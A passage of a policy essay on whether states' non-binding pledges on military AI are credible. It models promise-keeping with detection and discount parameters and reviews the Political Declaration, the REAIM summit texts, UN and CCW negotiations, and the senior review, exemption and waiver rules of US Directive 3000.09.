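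One action can both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that a state must pay for mobilisation whatever happens and also becomes more likely to win if war breaks out. Leaders can bluff in his model, unlike in models where a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands. Spending on control can also have both effects. A radio link that resists jamming costs money at once and later makes the promise easier to keep, because operators who insist on being able to stop an attack will have to forgo fewer attacks. But an army that did not care about promises would also want the link, so a rival should not take its purchase as proof of good faith.

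Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats creating commitments and sending costly signals as two of the main ways international institutions might influence states. Endorsing a non-binding declaration probably does little of either. A government gives up almost nothing by endorsing one and is unlikely to lose an election for ignoring it.

### Why states choose looser pledges

States that want others to believe their promises often choose "soft law", meaning commitments short of full legal obligation, and leave out monitoring and ways to settle disputes. Guzman, in a law article on the design of international agreements, finds this puzzling. International law already offers few means of enforcement, and these choices make the promises even less credible.

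Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, argues that states often want their agreements to be loose. States use treaties to make promises more credible by staking their national reputation on them. They choose informal agreements to make a less visible pledge, avoid the politics of ratification, act quickly and quietly, and stay free to modify or renounce the terms. When a government chooses a non-binding pledge on military AI, others can reasonably suspect that it wanted to be able to back out.

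States can also have more innocent reasons for choosing informal deals over treaties. The SALT II treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arms took seven years to negotiate, and the US Senate never ratified it. A treaty on military software that took as long might describe systems no longer in use. Informal deals can also settle important matters, such as the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union. But missiles are large and removing them is a single act, while keeping software under control is a continuing activity that mostly happens out of sight.

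Informal promises can also collapse because one side thinks, rightly or wrongly, that the other has already cheated. Lipson gives the example of European central banks, which tacitly agreed not to exchange their main dollar holdings for gold. Germany and France pulled out once they concluded that Washington had stopped holding down inflation, which it had tacitly promised to do. A tacit agreement has no text that could settle such a dispute.

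Agreements are also vulnerable when one side benefits immediately and the other has to wait, according to research on foreign investment that Lipson cites. A government that endorses a pledge on military AI gets the diplomatic credit that day, but the expensive parts, such as retesting or withdrawing a weapon, come years later.

### A model of when a promise pays

Lipson's notes treat reputation as an asset that a state can invest in or use up. If the state cares enough about the future, its reputation is worth more than anything it could gain by cheating. A simple model can be used to calculate how much the state must care about the future for this to hold.

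Each year, a state either keeps its promise or secretly breaks it. It receives:

- *c* in each year while it and the other states keep the promise;
- *d* in a year when it cheats, which is more than *c*;
- *p* in every later year once others have caught it, which is less than *c*, because they stop restraining themselves and stop trusting it.

Others detect cheating with probability *q* each year. The state discounts each future year by a factor δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 9 today.

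Cheating for one year brings an extra *d* − *c*. If others catch the state, it loses *c* − *p* in every year after that. A loss of 1 in every future year, starting next year, is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Since others catch the state only with probability *q*, its expected loss is *q*(*c* − *p*)δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise therefore pays if

*d* − *c* ≤ *q*(*c* − *p*) × δ/(1 − δ).

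Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (*d* − *c*) / ((*d* − *c*) + *q*(*c* − *p*)).

A state that escapes detection faces the same choice the next year, so if cheating for one year is not worthwhile, cheating for several years will not be either.

Suppose *c* is 3, *d* is 5 and *p* is 1. If others always detect cheating, the threshold is 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5, and even a fairly impatient state will keep its promise. If they detect it only one year in ten, the threshold is 2/(2 + 0.2), or about 0.91. Now suppose a war raises *d* to 9, because a weapon free of restrictions is worth more in combat. The threshold rises to 0.75 with certain detection and to about 0.97 with detection one year in ten. In that last case, only a state that values next year almost as much as this one will keep its promise. Lipson similarly observes that states facing war are reluctant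 to rely too heavily on their allies' earlier commitments, however formal or sincere.

The numbers are invented, so only the direction in which they move is meaningful. The model also leaves out several things that matter for weapons.

The calculation assumes that others never forgive. With δ at 0.95 and *q* at 0.1, a state that cheats gains 2 but loses an expected 3.8 from permanent punishment, so the promise holds. If others forgive after five years, the expected loss falls to about 0.9 and the state will cheat. The calculation also assumes that the other states were restraining themselves, or at least that their good opinion was worth something. If they would have fielded whatever they liked anyway, *p* equals *c* and the state loses nothing by being caught.

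In the model, every state is also certain to survive into the next year. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on punishing a cheat later, because he may be dead by then. A government that expects to lose a war and fall as a result is in much the same position.

Lastly, the model has a single decision-maker who knows he is cheating, but a budget officer who cuts the staff monitoring a targeting tool may never have heard of the pledge.

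### When commanders want control anyway

The model assumes that the state gains by cheating, which may be wrong for much of what "governable" covers. Commanders do not want weapons they can't stop. A runaway drone may hit their own troops, waste ammunition or start a fight they were trying to avoid. If the state doesn't gain by cheating, *d* is no greater than *c*, and it will keep the promise however little it cares about the future and however poor the outside checks are.

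The American reaction to the Patriot shootdowns in 2003 supports this view. During the war, American commanders put the launchers on standby, and the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its approval. They did so because the batteries were killing airmen on their own side, not because a treaty required it.

This is a good reason not to dismiss the pledges altogether. But commanders no longer have an interest in control in several situations, including some of those that worry other states most.

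Speed is one factor in whether a state's promise is credible. If a missile will arrive in 10 seconds and a crew needs 12 seconds to use its veto, the crew will not insist on having one.

Jamming also gives commanders a reason to let weapons operate without human control. Suppose an army launches 100 loitering munitions and the enemy jams 60 of them. If the jammed munitions continue on their own, suppose 50 hit proper targets, 4 hit the wrong vehicle and 6 miss. Making them abort would prevent the 4 mistakes but give up the 50 hits, and many commanders would not accept that.

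Delay weakens a military's interest in revising a system more than its interest in being able to stop it. Retesting a drone may take months, and a unit in combat may prefer a drone with a known fault to no drone, especially if its commander will have moved to another post before the tests finish.

Then there is the expense. Monitoring staff and reserve analysts compete for money with ammunition.

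Self-interest is also a weaker motive for fixing a fault that harms someone else. A targeting tool that is slightly biased toward classifying civilian vans as military transport does not directly endanger the army using it. Commanders may still care, for legal and moral reasons or because civilian deaths help the enemy recruit. But they will probably notice such a fault later than one that kills their own pilots, and put less effort into fixing it.

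### The sceptic's five premises

A sceptic about promises to keep military AI governable and revisable can argue as follows:

1. The wording is loose, so a state can do a great many things and still claim to have complied.
2. The state that made the promise can cancel it alone and cheaply.
3. Weapons stay in service for longer than the governments that made promises about them stay in office.
4. The gain from breaking the promise peaks in war.
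5. Nobody outside can check whether the state is keeping it.

The sceptic concludes that other states should not rely on the promise.

Each premise corresponds to a number in the model. Loose wording lowers *q* because other states cannot agree that they have seen a breach, and lack of inspection lowers it because they do not see the breach at all. Being able to cancel openly with little penalty raises *p*. War raises *d*, and changes of government lower δ because today's leaders care less about a reputation that their successors may throw away.

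The table starts from a promise that a state would comfortably keep (*c* = 3, *d* = 5, *p* = 1, *q* = 1, δ = 0.9) and changes one thing at a time. All the values are invented.

| What changes | Gain from one year's cheating | Expected later loss | Does the state keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 18 | Yes |
| Loose wording (*q* = 0.5) | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Cheap cancellation (*p* = 2) | 2 | 9 | Yes |
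| Changes of government (δ = 0.75) | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| War (*d* = 9) | 6 | 18 | Yes |
| Little outside checking (*q* = 0.1) | 2 | 1.8 | No, narrowly |
| All five (*q* = 0.05) | 6 | 0.15 | No |

With these values, the promise holds against any one of the first four problems but not against all four together. Even if outsiders can see everything, the gain is then 6 and the expected loss 1.5. War and changes of government together are enough to make the state indifferent, with the gain and the expected loss both at 6. The sceptic's case therefore depends largely on the problems arising at once, which they might well do in a long war. Someone defending the promise does not have to refute all five premises. With the other values at their starting levels, a one-in-nine chance of detection is enough for the promise to hold in peacetime, and a one-in-three chance is enough in war.

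The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the state gains something by breaking the promise. Where commanders want control for their own reasons, all five premises can be true without giving anyone reason to doubt that the state will do what it promised. A foreign government might distrust a pledge entirely and still be confident that an army will try to switch off a drone that has turned back towards its own trenches. It has much less reason to be confident that the army will try to switch off a jammed drone over a town on the enemy's side of the front.

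## The Political Declaration, the REAIM documents and the UN talks

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a good document for testing the sceptic's first premise, that the wording is loose. It is two pages long, and Steene and Jenks have gone through it clause by clause.

### The ten measures

The Declaration has ten measures, lettered A to J. Each begins "States should", and six also contain "appropriate" or "appropriately". Measures C (oversight by senior officials), I (testing through the life cycle) and J (safeguards such as deactivation) bear most directly on fielded systems. The Declaration gives no examples of a breach, so those in the table are invented. They are meant to show conduct that no endorsing government could easily defend.

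| Measure | What states should do | Conduct that would clearly break it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Make their armed forces adopt and implement the principles | Endorsing the Declaration and never telling the armed forces to do anything about it |
| B | Take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep the use of AI lawful | Fielding an AI weapon without a legal review, training in the law of war or any other legal check |
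| C (senior review) | Have senior officials "effectively and appropriately" oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence AI | Fielding an AI weapon that no senior official has heard of |
| D | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | Never checking whether a recognition system makes more mistakes about some people than others |
| E | Have the relevant staff exercise appropriate care | Sending a system to a unit without telling the crew about a known fault |
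| F | Make methods, data and documentation transparent to their own defence staff, who can audit them | Buying software whose supplier refuses to show the military any records |
| G | Train the people who use or approve AI to understand its limits | Giving a headquarters a targeting tool and no instruction in how it fails |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Buying a system and leaving units to find something to do with it |
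| I (life-cycle testing) | Test safety, security and effectiveness, appropriately and rigorously, through the whole life cycle | Testing a drone once before purchase and never again, however often its software changes |
| J (deactivation) | Adopt appropriate safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect it and respond | Fielding a loitering munition with no time limit, no boundary and no way to abort |

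So the measures have some content, and a hurried or badly run army might well do several of the things in the right-hand column. The difficulty is with less extreme conduct.

Measure I calls for testing across the "entire" life cycle, but it sets no interval and does not specify which changes require a new test. Suppose an army updates a drone's software every month and runs a full test once a year. Eleven of every twelve versions reach the troops without a full test, yet the army can truthfully claim to test the drone throughout its life. Steene and Jenks explain that testing should be "appropriate" and "rigorous" so that it can vary with the damage a failure could do. This is sensible, but the army itself judges how much damage a failure of its drone could do.

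For systems that keep learning in use, states should ensure that "critical safety features" have not degraded, "through processes such as monitoring". Monitoring is only an example, so the doubts about it that GAO found at the Pentagon would not strictly show a breach.

Measure I also covers testing only within a system's "well-defined uses". Measure H requires every system to have such uses, but no measure plainly forbids using it for anything else. An army could test vehicle-recognition software over a desert and then use it over a city, breaking at most the vaguer promises about care and judgment. Hegseth's demand that Anthropic allow every use the Pentagon deemed lawful may already conflict with Measure H's requirement of "explicit, well-defined uses", although a supplier's licence can be broad while each unit's task is narrow.

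Measure C covers development and deployment but not use, which Steene and Jenks say other measures cover. As an example of good practice, they cite the two senior reviews in the Pentagon's directive. But the measure requires only oversight, not another senior review when a system changes. Each state also decides which applications are "high-consequence", so a government could include its missiles but leave out the software that proposes their targets.

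Deactivation is only one possible safeguard under measure J. Steene and Jenks add that safeguards can apply in design as well as in operations and need not involve a person. They mention automatic systems that monitor a space rocket and can destroy it, reacting faster than a human controller could. Such systems are good safeguards, but a state could also cite careful design as its only safeguard and have nothing that works after launch.

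Vague words can constrain people when courts apply them. Over many cases, for example, drivers and doctors have learned roughly what "reasonable" requires of them. No court or committee interprets the Declaration in this way, so each state decides for itself what "appropriate" means, and other states seldom see enough to disagree. Even measure F, on auditing, does not require that anyone outside a state's own defence establishment be able to audit its systems, as Steene and Jenks stress.

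In the closing list of commitments, the endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing the measures. A journalist could check this promise using public sources. A government that has published nothing has presumably broken it, unless it claims that no information was appropriate to release.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

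The United States published a first version in February 2023, and no other state publicly signed it. The November text came out of negotiations to win endorsements. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) thought most of the changes were minor or improvements. Some were improvements, such as the added mention of automation bias and the call for a system's methods and data to be transparent to defence staff as well as auditable by them.

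Other changes from the draft, which appeared in Inside Unmanned Systems, also loosened the promise. The clause on senior oversight covered "all" high-consequence AI in the draft, but the final text omits "all". The "effective" steps states were to take to keep their AI lawful became "appropriate" steps. Staff were to exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment", but the final text omits the phrase about human judgment. Monitoring of self-learning systems, like deactivation, went from a requirement to an example. The final text also drops the requirement that states publish their principles and a line about applying the measures to exports. The export line matters to armies that buy their AI abroad and depend on the seller to correct it.

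Depp also counted the promise of continued discussions among the losses, but it survives in the closing list.

The biggest loss from the draft was a sentence saying that states should maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The final text does not mention nuclear weapons. According to Depp, many signatories were reluctant to legitimise the weapons by agreeing to constrain them. The United States still supported the idea, which was already in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and in a joint statement with Britain and France. The sentence was therefore not removed because a state wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

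The sentence on human control over nuclear use returned in 2024, when the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action called such control essential (Fortune, 2024). Russia has since used softer language. In a 2026 report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, it said that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces.

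### Endorsers and follow-up

The Declaration had 32 endorsing states by 1 November 2023, 54 by March 2024 and 58 by November 2024. More than half of the states that had endorsed it by March 2024 were European, but Depp also mentions Libya, Singapore and the Dominican Republic. Nordot reported that spring that China and Russia had not endorsed it. Neither had India, Israel or Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons. Norway and the Philippines, both close US allies, had not yet endorsed it when Depp wrote.

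An endorsement presumably places little burden or restraint on a country with little military AI. Depp makes the related point that talking only to like-minded countries amounts to writing down an existing norm. He wanted the United States to try to win over undecided countries.

The State Department hosted the first plenary meeting of endorsing states on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Less public information is available about what followed. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn referred to the capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration and suggested that the REAIM summits take over some of it, which implies that the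 work had lapsed or was about to.

The present US administration seems to have neither renounced the Declaration nor reaffirmed it in public. Its conduct elsewhere, including a vote against a UN resolution on military AI and its absence from the A Coruña document, suggests little enthusiasm. The sceptic's second premise was that a state can cancel its promise with little penalty, and the penalty is even less if the state abandons the promise silently. Formal withdrawal gives critics a date and a decision to object to, but if a government just stops sending officials to meetings, other states may take years to conclude that it has abandoned the promise.

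### The three REAIM documents

The Hague summit's Call to Action had the widest political reach. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in an international law journal, reports that 57 governments endorsed it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which was not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it. The note quotes the Call's promise to continue the "global dialogue" and its invitation to states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. That left each government to decide what to do about systems already in service.

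REAIM's 2026 document, Pathways to Action, is much more specific. It recommends that states and others build responsible use into every stage from planning to monitoring and decommissioning, and link each system to the uses they have tested it for. They should consider risk assessments before deployment and update them regularly as systems, surroundings and threats change. They should also keep audit trails and documentation throughout the life cycle, and have ways to report incidents and learn from them. Software that advises people should "support, not replace" their judgment.

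Much of this would help an army revise a fielded system. With an audit trail and incident reports, an engineer can find a fault they might otherwise only suspect. But Pathways to Action mentions "loss of control" only as a risk and has no clause on the ability to switch a system off. The Declaration, though heavily qualified, does mention deactivation.

Pathways to Action also uses weaker wording than the Declaration. The Declaration says what "States should" do, while Pathways to Action invites "all stakeholders, as applicable", from governments to universities, to act, so an army that never updated a risk assessment would only have declined an invitation. Pathways to Action acknowledges that AI may advance faster than the methods for assuring its safety, which is a problem for any government that plans to field a system now and correct it later.

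| Document | Endorsers | United States | China | On systems after fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (The Hague, 2023) | 57 | Yes | Yes | Invites states to write their own frameworks |
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) | More than 60 | Yes | No | Human control over nuclear use |
| Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026) | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No | Monitoring, decommissioning, updated risk assessments, audit trails, incident reporting |

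The summit figures vary slightly by source. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives "more than 50" for The Hague and also reports that China endorsed the Hague text.

RSIS also compares Pathways to Action with the report of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that published five core recommendations in 2025. The summit text took up two and left out a permanent dialogue, a central network of experts and a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states did not want conditions on their arsenals, and notes that all of them opposed or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Depp's explanation for the 2023 deletion was nearly the opposite. Both explanations may be right, since a government willing to state its own policy may still refuse a treaty about it.

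### Why support fell at A Coruña

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit endorsed its document on the day. RSIS counted 40 endorsements by 26 February, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. Eleven countries, including Australia and Japan, have joined the original signatories listed in ABC Color's *Más de 30 Estados firman un manifiesto* (2026), while Costa Rica is now missing without explanation. Poland and the three Baltic states are not on the list. The current total is about a quarter lower than Seoul's, a smaller fall than the first reports suggested, but neither of the two largest military AI powers has endorsed the document.

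Several delegates said strain between Washington and its European allies, and uncertainty about that relationship, made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to be alone in having them. An adviser to the summit process said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones.

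Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that Jin, a Chinese commentator, thinks China is catching up quickly in military AI and wants to stay free to develop it. He also thinks both countries declined to join the declaration because such rules are hard to verify or enforce, so each fears the other would cheat. These explanations come from delegates and commentators, and the two governments may have had other reasons.

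The hesitation is some evidence that such pledges are not empty. Governments would hardly have worried about how concrete the text was if endorsing it had no consequences, so some of them must have expected it to constrain them, perhaps through embarrassment or pressure from allies. The evidence is weaker if they were mainly trying not to annoy Washington, because then the contents hardly mattered.

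### Votes in New York

Many governments want something more binding than a pledge. The UN General Assembly has been one place to pursue it, although its resolutions on military AI do not bind states either. It adopted two in December 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

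Resolution 80/58, which deals with military AI in general, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The resolution did little more than arrange three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026, so these states were objecting to the talks themselves or to what they might lead to.

Resolution 80/57, on lethal autonomous weapons, passed by 164 votes to 6, with China among the 7 abstentions. The same five states voted against it, joined by Belarus. The resolution urges the parties to the weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States had supported the previous year's resolution. Bruun and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the change of administration. The reversal shows how far a state's position can move in a year without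 any change in the weapons.

In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a further resolution calling for negotiation of an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could produce binding law, since states have already added protocols to it on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has led the work on autonomous weapons since 2017. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to draft, by consensus, elements of an instrument without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

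Progress was slow partly because the definition would determine which weapons a rule covered. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most states wanted to drop it, and some feared it would create a loophole for weapons that only injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, to exclude guided missiles. Britain and New Zealand thought "select" already included "identify".

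By 2025 most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but disagreed about its legal weight. Austria and Pakistan thought the law of war already implied such control, while the United States regarded it as useful guidance for complying with the law. India and Israel asked whether the phrase would apply at every stage, from design through deployment to use, which matters more for fielded systems than the dispute over legal weight.

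In early September 2026 the experts finished with a non-binding text that all 128 parties could accept, as HN24's *128 štátov prijalo nezáväznú dohodu o pravidlách používania autonómnych zbraní* (2026) reported. Consensus involved a concession to American and Russian negotiators, who at that session secured the deletion of the rule requiring a person to verify an AI-selected target. By then 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55% of its members. Their support referred to versions up to the start of that last session, so it does not necessarily extend to the final text.

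One objection can stop negotiations from opening under the convention, even when a majority wants them. At the review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about a hundred countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which autonomous drones are widely used, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer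 Robots'* (2026).

The delegates agreed on 21 November to a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties have moved from discussing elements to developing an instrument, but any of the states that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can block a binding protocol in 2028.

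It is unclear whether such a protocol would cover weapons after fielding. Bruun and colleagues list the sections of the late-2025 draft as a description of the weapons, the application of the law of war, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure compliance, and accountability. A duty to retest a weapon after a software update could fit under compliance, but neither their account nor the press reports on the 2026 text mention one. Among the texts that states have endorsed, measure I of the Declaration and the updated risk assessments in Pathways to Action come closest to such a duty, but neither is legally binding.

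### In defence of non-binding pledges

Defenders of the pledges can first point to how quickly states can agree on them. The Declaration went from an American draft to 32 endorsers in less than nine months. States began discussing autonomous weapons under the convention in 2014 and now hope to have an instrument, possibly non-binding, in 2028. But the comparison makes the Declaration look better than it should, because its negotiators reached agreement quickly by removing the most contentious sentence and softening others.

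The pledges also give officials a common vocabulary. The Declaration avoids the argument over definitions by explaining how AI and autonomy "may be understood", then sets out practical steps such as testing, documentation and training. These terms are useful to someone buying equipment. A Kenyan official negotiating for a drone can point out that Kenya has endorsed Pathways to Action and ask the seller for the audit trail.

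Smaller militaries may gain the most from advice and training. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI in 2025, only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 that answered a similar request on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues think this suggests that states are better able to deal with autonomous weapons, or have more developed positions on them. Some governments may fail to keep a promise about testing because they have no test range and nobody who knows what to test for. Advice and training can make their promises more believable in a way that a penalty would not. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that Kenya hosted the African consultations for REAIM in 2024 and 2025. Horowitz and Kahn think the summits should concentrate on helping states in this way, whether or not Washington and Beijing take part.

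Finally, a pledge may lead to law. Steene and Jenks call the Declaration "only a first step". The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the REAIM summits, went on to sponsor the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI, which gives this view some support.

Campaigners for a treaty see the pledges as a way to avoid one. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the February draft among the weakest proposals by any state in the UN talks, and an official of the campaign called it an attempt to "radically undermine" efforts towards a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was less critical. The American record gives the campaigners some support, because the United States opposed a binding agreement before the Declaration and still opposes one three years after it.

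The value of the pledges depends largely on what would have happened without them. The United States was not about to sign a treaty in 2023, so for American weapons the realistic alternative to the Declaration was no international promise. For the hundred or so states that want binding rules, the alternative could be a treaty of their own, negotiated in the General Assembly or outside the UN, as states did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The pledges would be harmful if they drew these states away from such a treaty, but there is little sign of that, since many of them have endorsed a pledge and still want binding rules. Their treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel. If it covered only autonomous weapons, as the Geneva talks do, it would also leave out software that proposes targets to a headquarters. For that software, the Declaration and Pathways to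 Action would still be the main promises other states had.

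## US Directive 3000.09 and its review requirement

The Pentagon's rules for its own autonomous weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, are much more detailed than anything Washington has promised other governments. The directive grew from 15 pages in 2012 to 24 in 2023. The additions include ethical principles, a flow chart for officials and a working group to advise them, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits. The directive bans no particular weapon and controls autonomous weapons mainly through senior review, which requires top Pentagon officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding.

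### Which weapons need senior review

Under paragraph 1.2.c of the Department of Defense directive, an autonomous weapon needs senior review unless its intended use falls within one of four exemptions. The requirement also covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and existing weapons modified to make them autonomous.

The exemptions depend on how the Pentagon intends a weapon to function, which may differ from what the weapon can do. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous one. On a plain reading, that exempts even a drone that could attack tanks by itself, if the Army buys it only to attack tanks that an operator has picked. The directive makes combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US military operations, responsible for ensuring that nobody later uses or modifies a weapon outside the exemptions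 without specific approval.

### Who approves, and what they check

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place. Any of the three can block the weapon by refusing, in which case the flow chart ends at "Do not develop or field the system."

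Formal development begins roughly when engineers have finished a preliminary design, so the first review is mostly about plans. Officials check, for example, that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment and that there is a plan for realistic tests. By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Lawyers must have finished the legal review begun before development. For weapons that use AI, officials must also verify consistency with the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan, much of which was still unfinished in April 2026.

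A weapon that the Pentagon develops and then fields must pass both reviews. A drone that it buys ready-made would presumably face only the second, when design changes cost more. This will matter more if Hegseth gets the armed services to buy finished products quickly. The services cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype, because the directive's definition of fielding includes prototypes in operational use. The definition excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

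Approvals do not expire. The directive does not require the three officials to review a weapon again after five or ten years, or to check whether it has behaved as they expected. It also has no procedure for revoking an approval or withdrawing a fielded weapon, which is a surprising omission in the main American rule on keeping weapons under control.

### Monitoring, retesting and switching off

Once a weapon is in service, most duties fall on its owner, such as the Army or the Navy, even if the weapon is exempt from senior review. The owner must provide for monitoring that identifies when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for more testing. It arranges this monitoring with the research under secretary and the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must also monitor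 the AI in autonomous weapons and advise the defense secretary. With four offices involved, each could easily assume another was monitoring, and some officials in GAO's October audit did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects.

The monitoring is meant only to establish when to test again. If the new tests went badly, the owner would have to decide what to do under its ordinary rules.

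When testers retest a system after a change, as Section 3 requires, they must look for new "operating states", meaning conditions the system can be in, such as searching, tracking or waiting for an operator. If an update to a loitering munition adds a state in which it continues the attack after losing its link, the testing director can order tests of how it behaves in that state.

The update also adds new routes from one state to another. A munition with four states has at most 12 such routes, and a fifth state raises the maximum to 20. Under the directive, a change to the record of these routes, called a state transition matrix, "may require" a new operational test of the whole weapon, and the testing director decides whether it does. Changes to the matrix are a sensible trigger for testing because a few lines of code that let a munition pass from tracking to attacking without an operator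 matter more than thousands of lines that sharpen the display.

Paragraph 1.2.a requires the controls to give trained operators "clear procedures" to "activate and deactivate system functions". This rule also covers every weapon within the directive, including those exempt from senior review. Because the requirement is about procedures, a well-labelled switch that works only while the radio link does might satisfy it. For weapons that need senior review, the three officials check the procedures before fielding. For exempt weapons, the check is left to the service that owns them.

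### The exemptions

Apart from semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts three kinds of weapon from senior review:

- weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks;
- weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, for example by jamming a drone's radio.

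All three kinds of exempt weapon may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. The first two kinds must also be operator-supervised, meaning that an operator can step in and end an engagement. This gives engineers a reason to preserve control, since a ship-defence system that its crew could not stop would lose its exemption.

Such weapons need automation because missiles arrive too fast for people to react, but that is a poor reason to skip a review that would take place years earlier. A better reason is that the three officials who conduct the review are busy and should spend their time on unfamiliar weapons, leaving familiar ones to the services. However, familiar weapons can also kill the wrong people. Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in 2003, and a battery that defends a base against missiles would probably be exempt under the present rules.

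### What the directive leaves out

Other systems fall outside the directive altogether, so even its rules on testing and deactivation do not apply to them. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers to the target, and anything that is not a weapon.

Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, which might seem the plainest example of an autonomous weapon because they strike without an operator and cannot be recalled. States have separate rules on mines, which may be why the Pentagon left them out, but the exclusion also covers sea mines with software that recognises ships. The exclusion of cyber capabilities is also significant, because a program that breaks into enemy networks and selects what to disable there could spread to computers that nobody meant to touch, perhaps after its operators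 had lost contact with it.

Systems that are each excluded or exempt from senior review can work together in an attack. For example, a drone finds a vehicle, targeting software recommends an attack, an officer accepts the recommendation, and a homing missile flies to the vehicle. The drone is unarmed, the software is not a weapon, and the missile is semi-autonomous because the officer selected the target. No part of this chain needs senior review, even if the officer has only a few seconds for each decision. The Pentagon's 2020 principles still apply to any AI in the chain, including the promise that people can deactivate it, but the three officials have no say over it.

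### The waiver for urgent need

Under paragraph 4.2, any one of the four officials who take part in senior review may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver can set aside paragraph 1.2.c, which requires the approvals, and all of Section 4, which contains the checklists, so it covers the review of modified weapons as well as new ones. The rules on testing, monitoring and deactivation are in other sections, so operators must still have a procedure for switching off a weapon that gets a waiver, but senior officials would no longer have to verify that the procedure works.

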